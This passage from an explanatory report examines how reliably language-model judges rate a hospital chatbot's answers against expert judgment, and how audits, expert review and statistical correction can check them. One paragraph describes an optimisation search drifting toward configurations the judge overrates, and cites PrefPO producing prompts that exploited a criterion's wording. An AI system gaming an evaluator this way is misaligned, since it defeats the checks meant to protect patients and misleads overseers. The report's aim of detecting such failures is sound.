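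On closer inspection, Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at spotting what a response contained than what it left out. It marked a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings but passed the English original, which lacked them too. This is worrying for the paracetamol question, where the danger may be a missing line about double-strength syrup. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. Its judges are also no longer the strongest available.

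Repeating a query to the same judge may not reveal a single underlying ranking either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas and two kinds of factual question. If a model had a single ranking with independent noise, and picked X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time, it would pick X over Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even with the prompt and the order held fixed, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted their choices better. A 60–40 split from a judge may therefore mean that it uses a helpfulness-first ranking 60% of the time and a harmlessness-first ranking otherwise, in which case more repeats would only measure the mixture more precisely. The number of rankings depended on the type of question as well as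 the model. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas and about three for jokes.

Newer models still have this problem on harder judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before finalizing their scores, and the benchmark kept only labels given with strong confidence. A human researcher would match the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time (95% confidence interval about 50% to 69%), which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few pairs.

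A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and no web search. More effort might raise both figures.

*InsightPro* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a similar task. Three experts scored 72 research ideas, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59, but on soundness it was lower than the experts' correlation with one another. The ideas came from six systems, so some may have been plainly better than others, whereas TASTE requires a choice within each pair. A model that matches the experts' agreement with one another may also still have room to improve. If the experts' errors are independent, a judge that knew each idea's true merit would have a correlation of about 0.75 with a single expert.

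### Testing a judge where it will work

A judge can have high average agreement with experts and still be unreliable on the comparisons that determine the frontier. Suppose a test set has 200 pairs involving the poor configuration C and 100 pairs among A, B and M. A judge that is right on 98% of the first group and 60% of the second scores 85% overall but is nearly useless for choosing what to deploy. The test pairs should come from the frontier and use real prompts of the kind the hospital expects, and agreement should be measured separately for each objective.

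The experts and the judge should answer the same question. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), the experts received the judge's criteria word for word and saw the proposals in random order without knowing their source. But they ranked four proposals at once while the judge compared two, which may explain some of the disagreement. The judge's agreement with experts also needs a human benchmark. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares how often each judge and each individual reviewer agree with a panel. The panel must exclude the vote of the reviewer being compared, because including it would inflate that reviewer's agreement.

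A language model that judges harmlessness should be checked for how often it passes dangerous answers. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how AI systems controlling robots respond to risks, reports this rate separately. On one of its two tracks, GPT-5 as the judge passed 3 of the 51 responses (5.9%) that two experts had failed. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

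Three experts judging 100 frontier pairs on two objectives would need about 25 hours at MedArena's average pace. If the language model judge agreed with the majority of experts on 80 of the 100 pairs for one objective, the confidence interval for its agreement rate would be 71% to 87%. The hospital should also swap the order of the answers, reword the question and check that changing the written priorities changes the judge's choices.

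Passing these tests once isn't enough, because a search selects whatever scores highest, which can include configurations the judge overrates. If the judge overrates answers with disclaimers, the search will drift towards configurations that add them. This is how PrefPO produced prompts that exploited the wording of a criterion. Experts should therefore judge a fresh sample from the search's final configurations.

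### Dividing the comparisons

A language model judge can reject configurations like C early on, where it is reliable and saves experts time, with experts checking a sample before any configuration is discarded for good. Experts should answer the harmlessness queries near the frontier and the few queries used to infer their weights, since a judge would save little time there and its answers might not reflect their priorities.

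A middle option is to have experts review the cases where language model judges disagree. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used one language model to classify research papers and a second to check it. At one stage, people reviewed 34 cases where the two differed and agreed with the first model in 29. This approach saves experts time, but it misses errors that both models make. If two judges agree on 850 of 1,000 pairs and are both wrong on 8% of those, the experts miss 68 mistakes. A random audit of 100 agreed pairs would find about eight mistakes, enough to reveal the problem.

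An audit can also correct the judge's totals. Suppose the judge picks M over A on harmlessness in 70% of 2,000 pairs. On 200 other pairs that experts also judge, the judge picks M 69% of the time and the experts 61%. Subtracting this 8-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 62%. How much precision this adds depends heavily on how often the judge and experts agree. If they agree on 80% of pairs, the standard error is 3.3 points, hardly better than the 3.4 points from the 200 expert answers alone. If they agree on 95% and differ by 2 points overall, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, about the same as from 650 expert answers. Giving a weaker judge less weight in the correction helps somewhat, but a mediocre judge can't replace many experts, however many comparisons it makes.

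Adding model judges to the panel as extra voters is riskier. Three voters who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority on 90% of pairs if their errors are independent, but on only 80% if they all make the same errors. Copies of one model are likely to make the same errors. Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this, since Vishnubhotla's six judges had no shared definition of "safe". A mixed panel should report the experts' votes separately from the judges'. If any member, human or model, warns of serious harm, an expert should review the answer instead of the warning being averaged with the other votes.
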